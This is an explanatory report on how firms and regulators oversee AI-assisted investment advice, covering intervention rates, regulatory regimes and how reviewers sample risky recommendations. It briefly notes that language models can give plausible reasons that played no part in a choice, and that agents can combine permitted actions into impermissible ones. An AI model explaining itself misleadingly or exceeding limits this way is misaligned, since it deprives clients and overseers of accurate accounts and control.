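# Human oversight and intervention rates in AI-assisted investment advice

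## How AI-assisted investment advice is made and where a person can intervene

Human oversight of AI-assisted investment advice means checking, changing or stopping what an automated system recommends to a client or does with the client's money. These systems range from simple rules that match a questionnaire score to a portfolio to AI agents that place trades by themselves. A robo-adviser is a service that produces investment recommendations, or manages a portfolio, mainly by algorithm. The reviewer is the person at the firm who checks a recommendation and can change or stop it. A firm can calculate an intervention rate by dividing the number of times its people step in by the number of recommendations. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing where in the process a person could have stepped in.

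Much of the checking concerns suitability, meaning whether a recommendation fits the client's goals, finances, knowledge and tolerance for loss. Regulators require this in one form or another. A fund of technology shares may suit a 30-year-old with a secure salary but be quite wrong for someone who needs the money next year. Unsuitable advice can still make money, so an investment's return does not show whether the advice was suitable.

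From here on, this report uses an invented firm as its example. The firm produces 10,000 recommendations a month. A reviewer checks 2,000 of them before the client sees them, and the other 8,000 go through automated checks only. Reviewing one in five is realistic. In a 2025 survey of more than 4,100 advice firms by the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), firms reported reviewing around 30% of files for initial and replacement advice and around 20% for ongoing advice. Some reviewed no files for certain types of advice. The comparison is loose because a file check can come after the client has already invested, which is too late to block the recommendation.

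### One recommendation from start to finish

One client of the invented firm has £50,000 to invest, a good salary and no great fear of losses. The client says so in the online questionnaire, and adds in the comments box that £45,000 is for a house deposit in two years. The firm may not have written the questions, since about 80% of the firms in the FCA survey use external risk-profiling questionnaires when they judge how much loss a client could bear. A person can already intervene at this stage by phoning the client about two conflicting answers or by holding the case until the client fills a gap. Rewriting a bad question affects more cases, because it changes what the firm learns about every later client.

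Software then converts the answers into a score and the score into a risk profile, in this case "balanced". The scoring formula does not use free text, so the house deposit does not affect the profile. Someone with the authority could lower the profile by hand, but only if someone is assigned to review the file this early.

The profile leads to a model portfolio, a ready-made mix of funds for clients at that risk level. Morningstar's *Robo-Advisor Report* (2025) finds that the typical digital provider offers portfolios of low-cost exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares and mostly track an index) at several risk levels. Human advisers also use model portfolios, often ones built by third parties. Third-party models held $934 billion at the end of March 2026, up 46% in a year, and Morningstar's *2026 US Model Portfolio Landscape* (2026) attributes a third of that to one provider,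 BlackRock. A reviewer can move one client to a different model. Whoever runs the model decides whether to change it, such as by dropping a fund or cutting the share of equities, and any change affects every client who holds the model.

In other services, a language model drafts both the recommendation and the letter explaining it. The reviewer then has to check the letter as well as the portfolio. The letter can contain errors that a lookup table could not produce, such as a reason for investing that the client never mentioned.

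Suppose the balanced portfolio holds 60% in shares. If shares fall by 30% and everything else keeps its value, the client's £50,000 becomes £41,000, which is £4,000 short of the deposit. The recommendation is unsuitable, but it passes the automated checks because they cover missing answers and products closed to this type of client, not what the client writes in the comments box. A reviewer may read the comment and change the portfolio if the case is among the 2,000 selected for review, but the other 8,000 recommendations go out without review.

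The firm can withdraw a recommendation before delivering it to the client. After that, it can only contact the client and correct the advice. Once the client has accepted and the orders have gone through, a correction may mean selling at a loss. The client can also reject the advice or follow only part of it.

The software then rebalances the portfolio when market movements shift it from its intended mix, selling what has grown and buying what has shrunk. In a managed account, it does this without asking the client again. UK wealth managers monitor portfolios at intervals from daily to quarterly, according to the FCA's *Wealth management survey report 2026* (2026). A person can pause rebalancing for one account or all of them, or ask whether the client's circumstances have changed. This matters a good deal for the house buyer, because after a fall in share prices the software would buy more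 shares for someone who is about to need the cash.

### What counts as an intervention

An intervention is any recorded human act that changes, blocks, escalates or suspends what the system would otherwise have done. A reviewer who rewrites a confusing sentence about charges has therefore intervened, even if the advice itself stays the same.

Override is a narrower term. It means that the reviewer rejects the recommendation or makes a material change to it, meaning a change to its product, amount, risk level or timing. Moving the house buyer from the balanced portfolio into cash and short-dated bonds is an override. Escalation means passing a case to someone more senior or more expert for a decision, as when a reviewer sends a complicated pension transfer to a pensions specialist. Suspension means stopping all or part of the system for all affected clients. If the firm finds that a data supplier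 gave a bond fund the wrong risk rating, the head of compliance might suspend every recommendation that includes the fund.

Only recorded interventions count under the definition. If a reviewer gets an error fixed by phone and logs nothing, the intervention is missing from the figures even though it protected the client. Approving a recommendation doesn't count either, however long the reviewer spent on it.

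A client who ignores advice has not overridden it in this sense. The reviewer acts for the firm and judges whether the advice fits, while the client may refuse it because of a bad week in the markets or a relative's opinion. An experiment in the Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* shows that a client's agreement is also a poor measure of the advice's quality. Canadian adults divided a hypothetical $20,000 between equities, fixed income and cash after seeing a sound or unsound suggestion from a human, an AI tool or a human using an AI tool. People followed the human with the AI tool most closely, deviating 9% less than those advised by the human alone, though the difference was not statistically significant. In the first round, the unsound suggestion put 20% in cash, which is very high, but participants tended to choose about that much whatever the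 suggestion. They therefore appeared to follow bad advice more closely than good advice, and the researchers had to run a second round with different allocations and a control group that saw no suggestion.

A firm that adds client refusals to its overrides would be mixing two different things, and should keep two separate counts.

### Four arrangements in use

In a rule-based robo-adviser, software does nearly everything in the sequence above. Wealthfront, a large US example, had more than 1.5 million funded clients, $55.2 billion in investment products and $45.5 billion in cash accounts at the end of October 2026, according to MarketBeat's *What Wealthfront (WLTH) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. US-registered advisers of all kinds served 73.7 million clients in 2025, according to the Investment Adviser Association's *2026 Investment Adviser Industry Snapshot Shows Continued Growth in Demand*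 (2026), so Wealthfront's client base equals about 2% of that total. Staff in such a service would most naturally intervene by changing the rules and models, which affects many clients at once. Countries differ on whether this is enough. Canada requires human oversight of investment decisions that algorithms generate, while the Ontario Securities Commission notes that the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia appear to allow robo-advisers to run with little or no oversight.

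Hybrid services add human advisers to the same automated systems. Vanguard clients get access to live advisers from $50,000 and a dedicated one from $500,000, according to Condor Capital Wealth Management's *The Robo Report® Edition 38 Covering the Fourth Quarter of 2025* (2026). *Robos That Come With a Human Touch* (Huang, 2026) describes a shift from digital-only services to hybrids and reviews offerings from Betterment, Fidelity, J.P. Morgan, SoFi and others. Hybrid services are therefore widely available, but that doesn't show how many clients ever talk to an adviser, and advisers don't intervene when clients never contact them.

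In the third arrangement, a human adviser deals with the client and a language model does supporting work. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the FCA, gives two typical tasks, summarising a fact-find (the adviser's record of a client's circumstances) and drafting a suitability letter, which tells the client why the advice fits. In Fidelity Adviser Solutions' *AI adoption accelerates across advice firms* (2026), 40% of UK advisers say their firm is using or implementing AI for suitability assessment and reporting, up from 11% a year earlier. For meeting notes, the figure is 48%. The suitability figure is 62% at firms with six or more client-facing advisers and 24% at smaller ones.

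Other surveys found lower numbers, mostly because they are older. The FCA reported in August 2026 that 13% of wealth managers were using AI tools, but its data stop at the end of 2024. In the FCA's 2025 survey of advice firms, 14% of small firms and 52% of large ones said they would use AI in their advice processes. The "using or implementing" category is also broad, since it includes firms that have bought a tool but not yet switched it on.

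American advisers also use AI widely, but they have reservations about the advice itself. InvestmentNews' *For most advisors, AI turns from threat to competitive necessity* (2026) reports that 70% of 783 advisers surveyed in spring 2026 used at least one AI tool. Asked what they would never delegate to AI, 26% named product selection and 20% suitability analysis, according to PlanAdviser's *70% of Advisers Already Use AI Tools, Per Survey*. InvestmentNews' *Advisors warm to AI, but still have trust issues* reports a separate survey in which only 3% trusted AI-generated financial recommendations. Advisers seem much more willing to let AI write than to let it choose investments. This is only partly reassuring for oversight, because a well-written letter can make a poor choice harder to spot.

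The newest arrangement is an agent that acts within set limits. Robinhood, a US broker, launched one in May 2026. A customer connects an outside AI agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, to a dedicated account. The agent can read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts but can trade only in that one, and Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns that it can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to. At launch, Robinhood (2026) promised order previews "when appropriate" and a way to disable an agent instantly. A later page, Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, says that approval of each trade is on by default. It also states that Robinhood does not supervise, monitor or audit third-party agents, and that customers are responsible for the trades. This design has no reviewer in the sense defined above. It leaves intervention in individual trades to the customer, so a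 firm that copied it would have no override rate to report.

Like Robinhood, the broker Public.com offers trading agents. Launched in March 2026, they monitor markets and trade on strategies the user defines (*Public.com Launches AI Investing Agents*). It is unclear how many people give AI this much control. A global survey by the consultancy EY found that 49% of respondents had used AI to help with saving or investing in the past six months, and that 11% already let it manage their finances largely on its own (*Half of investors now turning to AI for financial decisions*, InvestmentNews, 2026). Research for the FCA in 2026 found that only 16% of UK consumers used AI for personal finance at all, mostly to explain and compare things. The two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, but 11% looks high for products this new.

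### The five human roles in the Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills to review how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. His July 2026 review sorts uses of AI into five roles of increasing AI autonomy, based on what is left for the human to do. The last column below shows what counts as an intervention in each role.

| Role | Who does what | Example in Mills | What intervening means |
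|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The human uses AI as a tool | Adviser has AI draft a suitability letter | Editing or discarding the draft |
| Collaborator | Human and AI plan and act together | Customer and chatbot build a savings plan | Changing direction partway through |
| Consultant | AI recommends, the human decides | AI compares products across the market; adviser directs and signs off | Rejecting or altering the recommendation |
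| Approver | AI prepares, the human authorises | Agent switches savings accounts; customer authorises each step | Withholding authorisation |
| Observer | AI acts within limits, the human monitors | Agent manages balances and bill payments | Stopping the agent or tightening its limits |

Of the roles in the table, intervention is easiest to define for the consultant and the approver, because the human decides on a finished proposal and an override is easy to identify. An operator's AI does nothing until the adviser uses its output, so there is hardly anything it "would otherwise have done", and the firm has to decide whether discarding a draft counts as an intervention. A collaborator's work blends with the AI's, so nobody can tell later what the human changed unless the firm saved the earlier versions.

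The review is slightly inconsistent about the consultant role. In its summary, the human decides, but in one of its diagrams, AI leads and the human gives guidance. The difference matters when counting overrides, because an adviser who only states preferences may never have to accept or reject the result.

Mills also distinguishes autonomy from automation. Adding AI to a process that was already automatic, such as a loan assessment, does not change the human's role. A robo-adviser that replaces its scoring rules with a machine-learning model therefore stays at the same point on the spectrum, though its mistakes may become less predictable.

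One firm can have several roles at once. At the invented firm, the reviewer is an approver for 2,000 recommendations a month. For the other 8,000, the firm's staff are observers at best. If someone is watching, they can suspend the system or correct advice that has already gone out. On Robinhood, a single setting moves the customer from approver to observer. Mills argues that a firm has to specify what the person "in the loop" is expected to do, what information they get, when they can intervene, and how challenge and escalation work, rather than just say that a person is involved. In the house buyer's case, the important information was one line in a comments box, and a reviewer who saw only the score and the portfolio would have approved the advice.

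## What financial regulators require of human oversight

Most financial regulators let a firm send out investment recommendations that no person has reviewed. Canada is the main exception among the regimes below, and Hong Kong expects a human check when a language model produces the advice. Elsewhere, a firm mainly has to prove that its advice was suitable and that responsible people had control of the system. None of these regulators requires a firm to calculate or report an intervention rate. Data protection law comes closest to doing so, because a reviewer who almost always agrees with the system may not count as a reviewer.

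### Canada

In Canada, a licensed person has to approve each client's portfolio even when software proposes it. *CSA Staff Notice 31-342*, 2015 guidance from the Canadian Securities Administrators, the umbrella body of the provincial regulators, describes the procedure. The client fills out an online questionnaire, and in most cases software then makes a preliminary choice of investor profile and model portfolio. An advising representative (an individual registered to give investment advice) checks that the profile reflects what the client reported and is responsible for making sure that the portfolio suits the client.

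Once the representative has approved a model portfolio, the firm can keep rebalancing the account to match it. The representative must review the portfolio again whenever the client's information changes, and the system should prompt clients to update that information at least once a year. Canada therefore requires human review of each client's portfolio, but not of each trade. If the invented firm were Canadian, its 8,000 unreviewed recommendations a month might be acceptable if they only rebalanced portfolios that a representative had already approved, but they would be very hard to defend if they included recommendations for new clients such as the house buyer.

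The representative does not always have to speak to the client. At most of the online advisers the Canadian Securities Administrators had seen, someone spoke to the client before the firm finished collecting information. A few called only when the answers raised questions. Regulators ask these firms to show how they identify clients who need a call, and may restrict them to simple products such as unleveraged exchange-traded funds. Their questionnaires should catch contradictions, such as a low tolerance for risk combined with a goal of maximum growth. The house buyer's tick-box answers were consistent with each other and contradicted only the buyer's written comment, so this kind of check would not have triggered a call, and the representative would have had to notice the comment.

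Before launch, the firm files its questionnaire, investor profiles and model portfolios with the regulator. It must document each client's information and employ enough representatives as its client numbers grow. Without the staffing requirement, a firm could keep its formal approval step while giving each representative more cases than anyone could properly read.

The Canadian Securities Administrators' *CSA Staff Notice and Consultation 11-348* (2024) applies the existing law to AI without adding new requirements. Its answer depends on how much the AI decides:

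- AI may help a registered adviser research investments and compare them with a client's needs. The adviser must take reasonable steps to verify the quality of the information and must not act on it automatically.
- AI may make some decisions without direct human intervention, such as rebalancing trades, if the firm sets narrow limits and people oversee the system. Firms should consult the regulator well before launching anything like this.
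- AI may not, in the regulators' view, replace the advising representative as the decision-maker for clients' investments, because it could not consistently meet the suitability rules.

For automated decisions in client accounts, the regulators want "a high degree of explainability". They reason that a firm cannot take responsibility for a decision it does not understand. This condition is hard for language models to meet because they can write a plausible reason for choosing a portfolio even if that reason played no part in the choice. Canadian firms must also keep records that demonstrate their suitability decisions, and a fluent explanation written afterwards would be weak evidence.

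The notice dates from December 2024, and its guidance covers only AI "in its current state". AI agents have improved a great deal since then, so the judgement that they cannot do the representative's job may not last. The legal responsibility of registered individuals, however, does not depend on how good the software is. A firm also cannot escape that responsibility by buying the system from someone else, since firms may outsource support work but not the suitability decision.

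Neither notice calls for firms to count interventions. The Canadian Securities Administrators do expect firms to test an AI system before and after adopting it, and to decide how they would continue operating if testing revealed serious faults.

### United States

US law treats investment advisers and brokers differently, and neither group has to put a person in front of every recommendation.

An investment adviser has a fiduciary duty to act in its clients' best interest and must have a reasonable basis for believing that its advice does so. The compliance rule under the Investment Advisers Act, Rule 206(4)-7, also requires advisers to adopt written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations, review them every year and appoint a chief compliance officer. An adviser can meet these requirements with an algorithm whose recommendations nobody reviews individually, as long as the algorithm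 gives sound advice and the firm supervises it.

Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued guidance on robo-advisers in 2017. It concentrates on what firms tell clients, whether questionnaires collect enough information, and whether compliance programmes cover the particular risks of automated advice. It suggests that firms describe how much people are involved in managing individual accounts, for example by saying that staff oversee the algorithm but may not monitor each client's account. So a US robo-adviser can have quite limited human oversight, but it should not let clients believe they are getting more.

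The SEC staff also suggested that firms disclose when they might "override" their algorithm, for example by halting trading in a stressed market. This report calls such a halt a suspension. An American firm that copies the SEC's wording into its log could count a trading halt and a change to one client's portfolio as the same kind of event.

SEC staff guidance on compliance programmes covers testing the algorithm's code before use, monitoring it afterwards and overseeing any outside company that develops or runs it. The guidance is not a rule, but it has some force because the SEC has brought enforcement cases over faulty algorithms.

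Some small advisers can register with the SEC, rather than with individual states, only because they give advice exclusively through an interactive website. This condition discourages human review, because recommendations that a reviewer rewrites by hand could look like advice from a person. A firm that relies on this exemption should consult a lawyer before allowing such rewrites.

Regulation Best Interest has applied to brokers since June 2020. A broker that makes a recommendation to a retail customer must use reasonable diligence, care and skill, and must not put its own interest ahead of the customer's. The regulation does not require the broker to write down the basis for each recommendation, although the SEC encouraged firms to do so in some cases. A broker that keeps no such record may later find it hard to show why its system recommended a risky fund to a cautious client.

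Rule 3110 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, comes closer to requiring human review. A firm's procedures must provide for a registered principal, a type of licensed supervisor, to review the firm's securities transactions and document the review in writing. However, the firm can use a risk-based system to choose which transactions to review in detail. Because the rule covers transactions, the review can come after the customer has acted on the advice. In the house buyer's case, a principal who saw only a purchase of a diversified fund would have little reason to object.

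FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, discusses generative AI in more detail. It suggests that firms log prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people check outputs for errors and bias. For AI agents, FINRA warns that they may act without human approval and advises firms to consider where a person should be in the loop. These are suggestions for meeting existing rules. A firm that followed them would have much of the data needed to calculate an intervention rate, but FINRA does not ask firms to calculate one.

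### United Kingdom

A UK adviser must assess whether a recommendation is suitable and explain to a retail client why it is. FCA rules do not require a person to make that assessment for every client, but two broader regimes affect how much oversight a firm needs. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals accountable for parts of the business, where they are expected to take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches.

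Mills's review for the FCA examined how well these regimes would work for each of its five human roles. Both work well for the operator, collaborator and consultant. They are harder to apply when a person only approves what the AI has prepared, and hardest when the person only observes. In that last role, a senior manager is still clearly accountable, but the firm may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control.

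At the invented firm, the same senior manager would answer for the 2,000 recommendations that a reviewer checks and the 8,000 that go out unreviewed. The reviewed cases have a person's decision on file, but for the rest the manager needs evidence about the system itself. Mills recommends that the FCA strengthen its expectations that firms monitor how a system behaves, keep testing it after launch, detect when it moves outside its expected limits and respond to the problems they find. Testing once is a poor safeguard because a supplier may update its model at any time, which can change how the system behaves.

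Client consent raises a similar difficulty, because a client may agree once to automatic rebalancing and never see the many small decisions the software then makes. Mills warns that this one-off consent may not be enough, and that harm may occur before the client is aware of it. The house buyer may have agreed to rebalancing without realising what it would do after a fall in share prices.

None of the firms that responded to the review wanted to change who is accountable, but many wanted to know what would count as reasonable steps when a system is more autonomous. The review does not answer that question, and its recommendations do not bind the FCA. It also says that better testing tools and less opaque models could make the problem easier.

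On 19 October, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives the examples of good and poor practice it had promised in March 2026 after a recommendation from the House of Commons Treasury Committee. It contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The FCA's publication covers AI that firms build, buy or give to staff as decision support, so a firm cannot treat an adviser's drafting tool as out of scope.

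Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports the FCA's warning that firms can rely too heavily on manual checks and gain false comfort while the underlying problem remains. Review can also turn into box-ticking. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains that if people often have to step in to prevent poor outcomes, the firm should consider changing the model or the way it uses it. A reviewer who moves 50 house buyers out of the balanced portfolio has protected those clients, but the FCA would want to know why the firm had not changed the questionnaire after the first few.

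Good practice includes defining in advance what triggers an escalation, and giving compliance, risk and audit staff the expertise and authority to intervene. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) describes firms that deployed AI tools before setting up governance, and then had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions. Adding governance later left gaps in accountability. The FCA also found gaps in documentation at firms that had no structured way to test and approve their uses of AI.

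According to Mondaq, boards should receive regular information that lets them monitor outcomes. This could include an intervention rate, but the FCA lets firms choose their measures. Smaller firms and those with limited uses of AI can apply simpler controls.

The closest the FCA comes to a reporting duty is its position on incidents. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that an FCA official, announcing the paper in a speech, said firms' incident reporting must include significant AI failures and near-misses. An override can be a near-miss, because the reviewer stopped unsuitable advice just before it reached the client. Reporting every override would be impractical, though, so a sensible firm would set a threshold, such as several overrides with the same cause, or one case that could have cost a client a large part of their savings.

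### European Union

EU investment law makes the firm responsible for its advice and lets it decide what role people play. Under MiFID II, the main EU law on investment services, a firm that gives advice must obtain the information it needs about a client, recommend only what is suitable and give retail clients a written statement explaining how the advice suits them. Article 54 of a 2017 delegated regulation provides that using an automated or semi-automated system does not reduce the firm's responsibility for the suitability assessment.

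The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, gives the details in its suitability guidelines, the current version of which has applied since October 2023. Firms that give robo-advice should tell clients how far people are involved and whether clients can ask to speak to a person. They should document the design of their algorithms, test them, control changes and have enough staff to review the advice in good time. They should also be able to detect errors and suspend the advice if an error is likely to make it unsuitable.

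ESMA thus treats suspension as a necessary power but leaves the review of individual recommendations to the firm's judgement. The invented firm could comply while reviewing only one in five recommendations, provided its other controls worked. It would still have to prove that all 10,000 were suitable, because the duty applies to each client. An intervention log would help the firm explain the advice it had changed, but would be of little use for the 8,000 recommendations that nobody reviewed.

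Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out detailed requirements for human oversight of high-risk systems, but investment advice is not on the Act's high-risk list in Annex III. The financial uses on that list are assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. A system that recommends portfolios may therefore be covered if it also decides whether a client can borrow against the portfolio. The European Commission can add uses to the list.

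Where Article 14 does apply, the developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also keep any automatic logs of events that it controls for at least six months. The Act does not require an override rate, even for high-risk systems.

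The Act as adopted in 2024 set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses in Annex III. A firm with a system on that list can check the date in the current consolidated text. For a firm that only gives investment advice, Article 14 is at most a useful design checklist.

### Hong Kong, Australia and Singapore

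Hong Kong is stricter than the EU about advice from language models. In a November 2024 circular, its Securities and Futures Commission classed using these models for investment recommendations, advice or research as high-risk. The circular says firms should validate and monitor the model, test whether small changes in a prompt alter its answers, and have a person check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user. A firm that reviewed only 2,000 of 10,000 model-written recommendations would fall well short of this.

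However, checking that advice is factually accurate does not show that it is suitable. A letter to the house buyer could accurately describe the balanced portfolio, its charges and its past returns even if the portfolio did not suit the buyer. A reviewer who checked only the facts would approve the letter, so a firm in Hong Kong should ask reviewers to check suitability in the same sitting.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission's Regulatory Guide 255, published in 2016, covers digital advice in general. Under the guide, a firm needs people who understand the technology and algorithms behind the advice, and at least one responsible manager who meets the training and competence standards for advisers. The firm should monitor and test its algorithms and be able to stop giving advice when it finds an error. The legal duty to act in the client's best interests applies whether the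 advice comes from a person or a program. A firm can meet these standards without a person approving every recommendation.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore takes a similar approach in its 2018 guidelines on digital advisory services. The board and senior management are responsible for overseeing the algorithms, and firms should check the quality of the advice by testing samples. In November 2025, the regulator consulted on proposed wider guidelines for AI risk. Financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI systems and assess how important each one is. They would also match their controls, including human oversight, to the risk, so a portfolio recommendation would receive more scrutiny than a meeting summary.

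### When a review counts as no review

Financial rules mostly don't specify what a reviewer must do for the review to be real. Data protection law covers this in more detail, because it gives people special rights over decisions that a computer makes alone.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A firm can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

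It is unclear how far Article 22 of the GDPR covers investment advice. A recommendation may not have a significant enough effect by itself, because the client can turn it down. The argument for applying Article 22 is stronger when a robo-adviser trades in a managed account or refuses to accept a client. A firm that is unsure would do well to let clients reach someone who can reconsider the decision.

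European data protection authorities explained in guidelines adopted in 2018 that a firm cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If someone routinely applies the system's result without any real influence over it, the decision is still automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and should consider all the relevant data, which at the invented firm would include the comments box.

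The EU's Court of Justice extended this reasoning in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, which scores how likely borrowers are to repay. When the applicant wanted to know more about the score, SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without an explanation from either company, because the lender did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA denied making a decision.

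The ruling was about credit, and a court might treat an investor's risk score differently. A low credit score can stop someone from getting a loan, while a risk score usually leads to a portfolio that the client can refuse. The court's approach should still concern advice firms that buy their risk-profiling tools from outside suppliers, as most firms in the FCA's 2025 survey did. If an adviser follows the supplier's score in almost every case, the adviser's signature may not be enough to show that a person made the decision.

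The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the country's version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules, in force since February 2026, allow more automated decisions than before but keep safeguards, including the right to human intervention. The definition of "meaningful" now matters more, because a firm that wrongly classes a decision as human may fail to offer those safeguards.

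In its guidance on AI, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, describes analysis of how often, and why, reviewers accept or reject a system's output as a key part of monitoring risk. If the monitoring shows that reviewers routinely accept the output and they cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed it, their decisions may effectively count as solely automated.

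This is the closest any regime here comes to asking for an intervention rate, but the guidance does not set or imply a minimum. If the invented firm's reviewer overrode only 10 of the 2,000 recommendations in a month, the recommendations may have been good, but the firm would still have to prove that the reviewer had considered the other 1,990. A log of overrides would not be enough because it leaves out approvals, so the firm would also need a record of what the reviewer saw and checked before approving a case. Ordering reviewers to reject a certain number of recommendations would be counterproductive, because it would raise the rate without making the reviews any more genuine.

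The table below compares the regimes. "No" in the last column means the regulator sets no specific duty to calculate or report a rate. Firms may still have to keep records from which someone could calculate one.

| Regime | Must a person review each recommendation? | What must the firm be able to prove? | Must it record or report an intervention rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | A registered adviser approves each client's profile and portfolio, but not each rebalancing trade | Suitability, and enough understanding of the system to take responsibility for it | No |
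| US investment advisers | No | Advice in the client's best interest, effective compliance policies and honest disclosure of the human role | No |
| US brokers | No, but a principal reviews transactions, with detailed checks based on risk | Care in making recommendations, and written evidence of supervision | No |
| United Kingdom | No | Suitability, good client outcomes and reasonable steps by senior managers | No, but the FCA expects incident reporting to cover significant AI failures and near-misses |
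| European Union | No | Suitability for each client, and tested and monitored algorithms | No |
| Hong Kong | Yes, for factual accuracy, when a language model produces the advice | Model validation and continued monitoring | No |
| Australia | No | Advice in the client's best interests, and tested and monitored algorithms | No |
| Singapore | No | Sound algorithms, management oversight and sample checks of advice | No |
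| EU and UK data protection | No, but significant decisions without meaningful review trigger extra safeguards | That the reviewer had real influence and assessed the case | No, but UK guidance treats acceptance and rejection counts as a key part of monitoring |

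## Setting up human review of individual recommendations

Most regulators leave it to the firm to decide which recommendations a person reviews, who reviews them and when, with what information, for how long and with what power to refuse. Appointing a reviewer does not settle these questions. In its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, examines twelve common assumptions about human oversight and finds them too optimistic. These include the assumptions that reviewers know what to do, that they have the authority to do it, and that the software will automatically refer unusual cases to them.

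Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a framework from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. They define oversight as a deliberate activity, which an organisation assigns to particular people and trains them to do. They judge it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, so completing many reviews is not in itself a success. The framework has three layers: people who check single outputs in real time, people who look for patterns across many outputs, and people who enforce rules and contracts. Reviewing individual recommendations belongs to the real-time layer, but a fault shared by every recommendation needs oversight of the algorithm itself.

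### Reviewing everything, a random sample or the risky cases

Reviewing all 10,000 of the invented firm's monthly recommendations at 12 minutes each would take 2,000 hours. A full-time reviewer has perhaps 120 hours a month for reviews after holidays, training and meetings, so the firm would need 17 reviewers. If it had only four, they could spend just under three minutes on each recommendation.

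People also dislike this kind of work and doubt that it does much good. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases, or on the kinds of answer the AI was likely to mark wrongly. The study used workshops with four small groups to explore how people experienced the task, so it doesn't show which approach catches the most errors.

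A random sample gives every client the same chance of a review and gives the firm an unbiased picture of its advice. But if the firm picks 2,000 of its 10,000 recommendations at random, about four in five of the unsuitable ones will go unreviewed.

The alternative is to use risk triggers, rules that send a recommendation to a reviewer when something about it suggests danger. Suppose triggers select 1,600 recommendations and the firm fills the other 400 places at random from the remaining 8,400. An unsuitable recommendation that sets off a trigger will reach a reviewer, and one that doesn't has about a 5% chance. If the triggers catch three quarters of the unsuitable recommendations, about 76% will reach a reviewer in total. If the triggers were no better than chance, they would catch 16% of the unsuitable recommendations and the random places would add another 4%, giving the same 20% total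 as random selection.

| Method | Chance that an unsuitable recommendation reaches a reviewer | Reviewers needed at 12 minutes a case |
|---|---|---|
| Review all 10,000 | 100% | 17 |
| Pick 2,000 at random | 20% | 4 |
| Pick 2,000 by trigger | 100% if it sets off a trigger, otherwise zero | 4 |
| Pick 1,600 by trigger and 400 at random | 100% if it sets off a trigger, otherwise about 5% | 4 |

A reviewer may still approve an unsuitable recommendation, and a firm can use seeded tests to find out how often that happens.

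### Choosing the triggers

The invented firm might start with these five triggers and adjust the thresholds as it learns from complaints and past errors:

- Contradictory answers, such as a client who plans to invest for ten years but expects to spend the money next year.
- Large or irreversible transfers, such as any recommendation that moves more than £100,000 or gives up a guaranteed pension income.
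- Signs of vulnerability, such as a recent bereavement, a serious illness or a relative who seems to be answering for the client.
- Complex products, such as funds that restrict withdrawals or investments that use borrowed money.
- Low model confidence or, in a rule-based system, a score within two points of the boundary between two risk profiles.

A money threshold is easy to apply, but a series of smaller recommendations can avoid it. Ten transfers of £15,000 would each fall below a £100,000 limit, so the firm should add up what it has recommended to the same client over, say, three months. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on AI agents, makes the same point about agents, that individually permitted actions can add up to something impermissible.

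Vulnerability is harder to put into a rule. The Paypers describes an FCA example of good practice in which a firm's chatbot used a live list of vulnerability signals to flag consumers who might need a human adviser. According to Lewis Silkin, the FCA also warns against relying too much on language models to find such signals without testing and safeguards. A firm could test its list or model on the records of clients whom advisers already know to be vulnerable and count how many it misses.

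Low confidence is probably the least reliable trigger of the five. A confidence score is only useful if the firm has checked it, for instance by confirming that recommendations scored at 90% prove suitable about 90% of the time. The software can also give a high score because it has left something out, such as the house buyer's comment about the deposit.

### Why triggers still need a random sample

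None of the five triggers would catch the house buyer. The tick-box answers are consistent, the sum is modest, the fund is simple, and nothing suggests vulnerability or low confidence. Triggers find only problems that someone at the firm has already thought of, so the firm should also review some recommendations that set off none of them.

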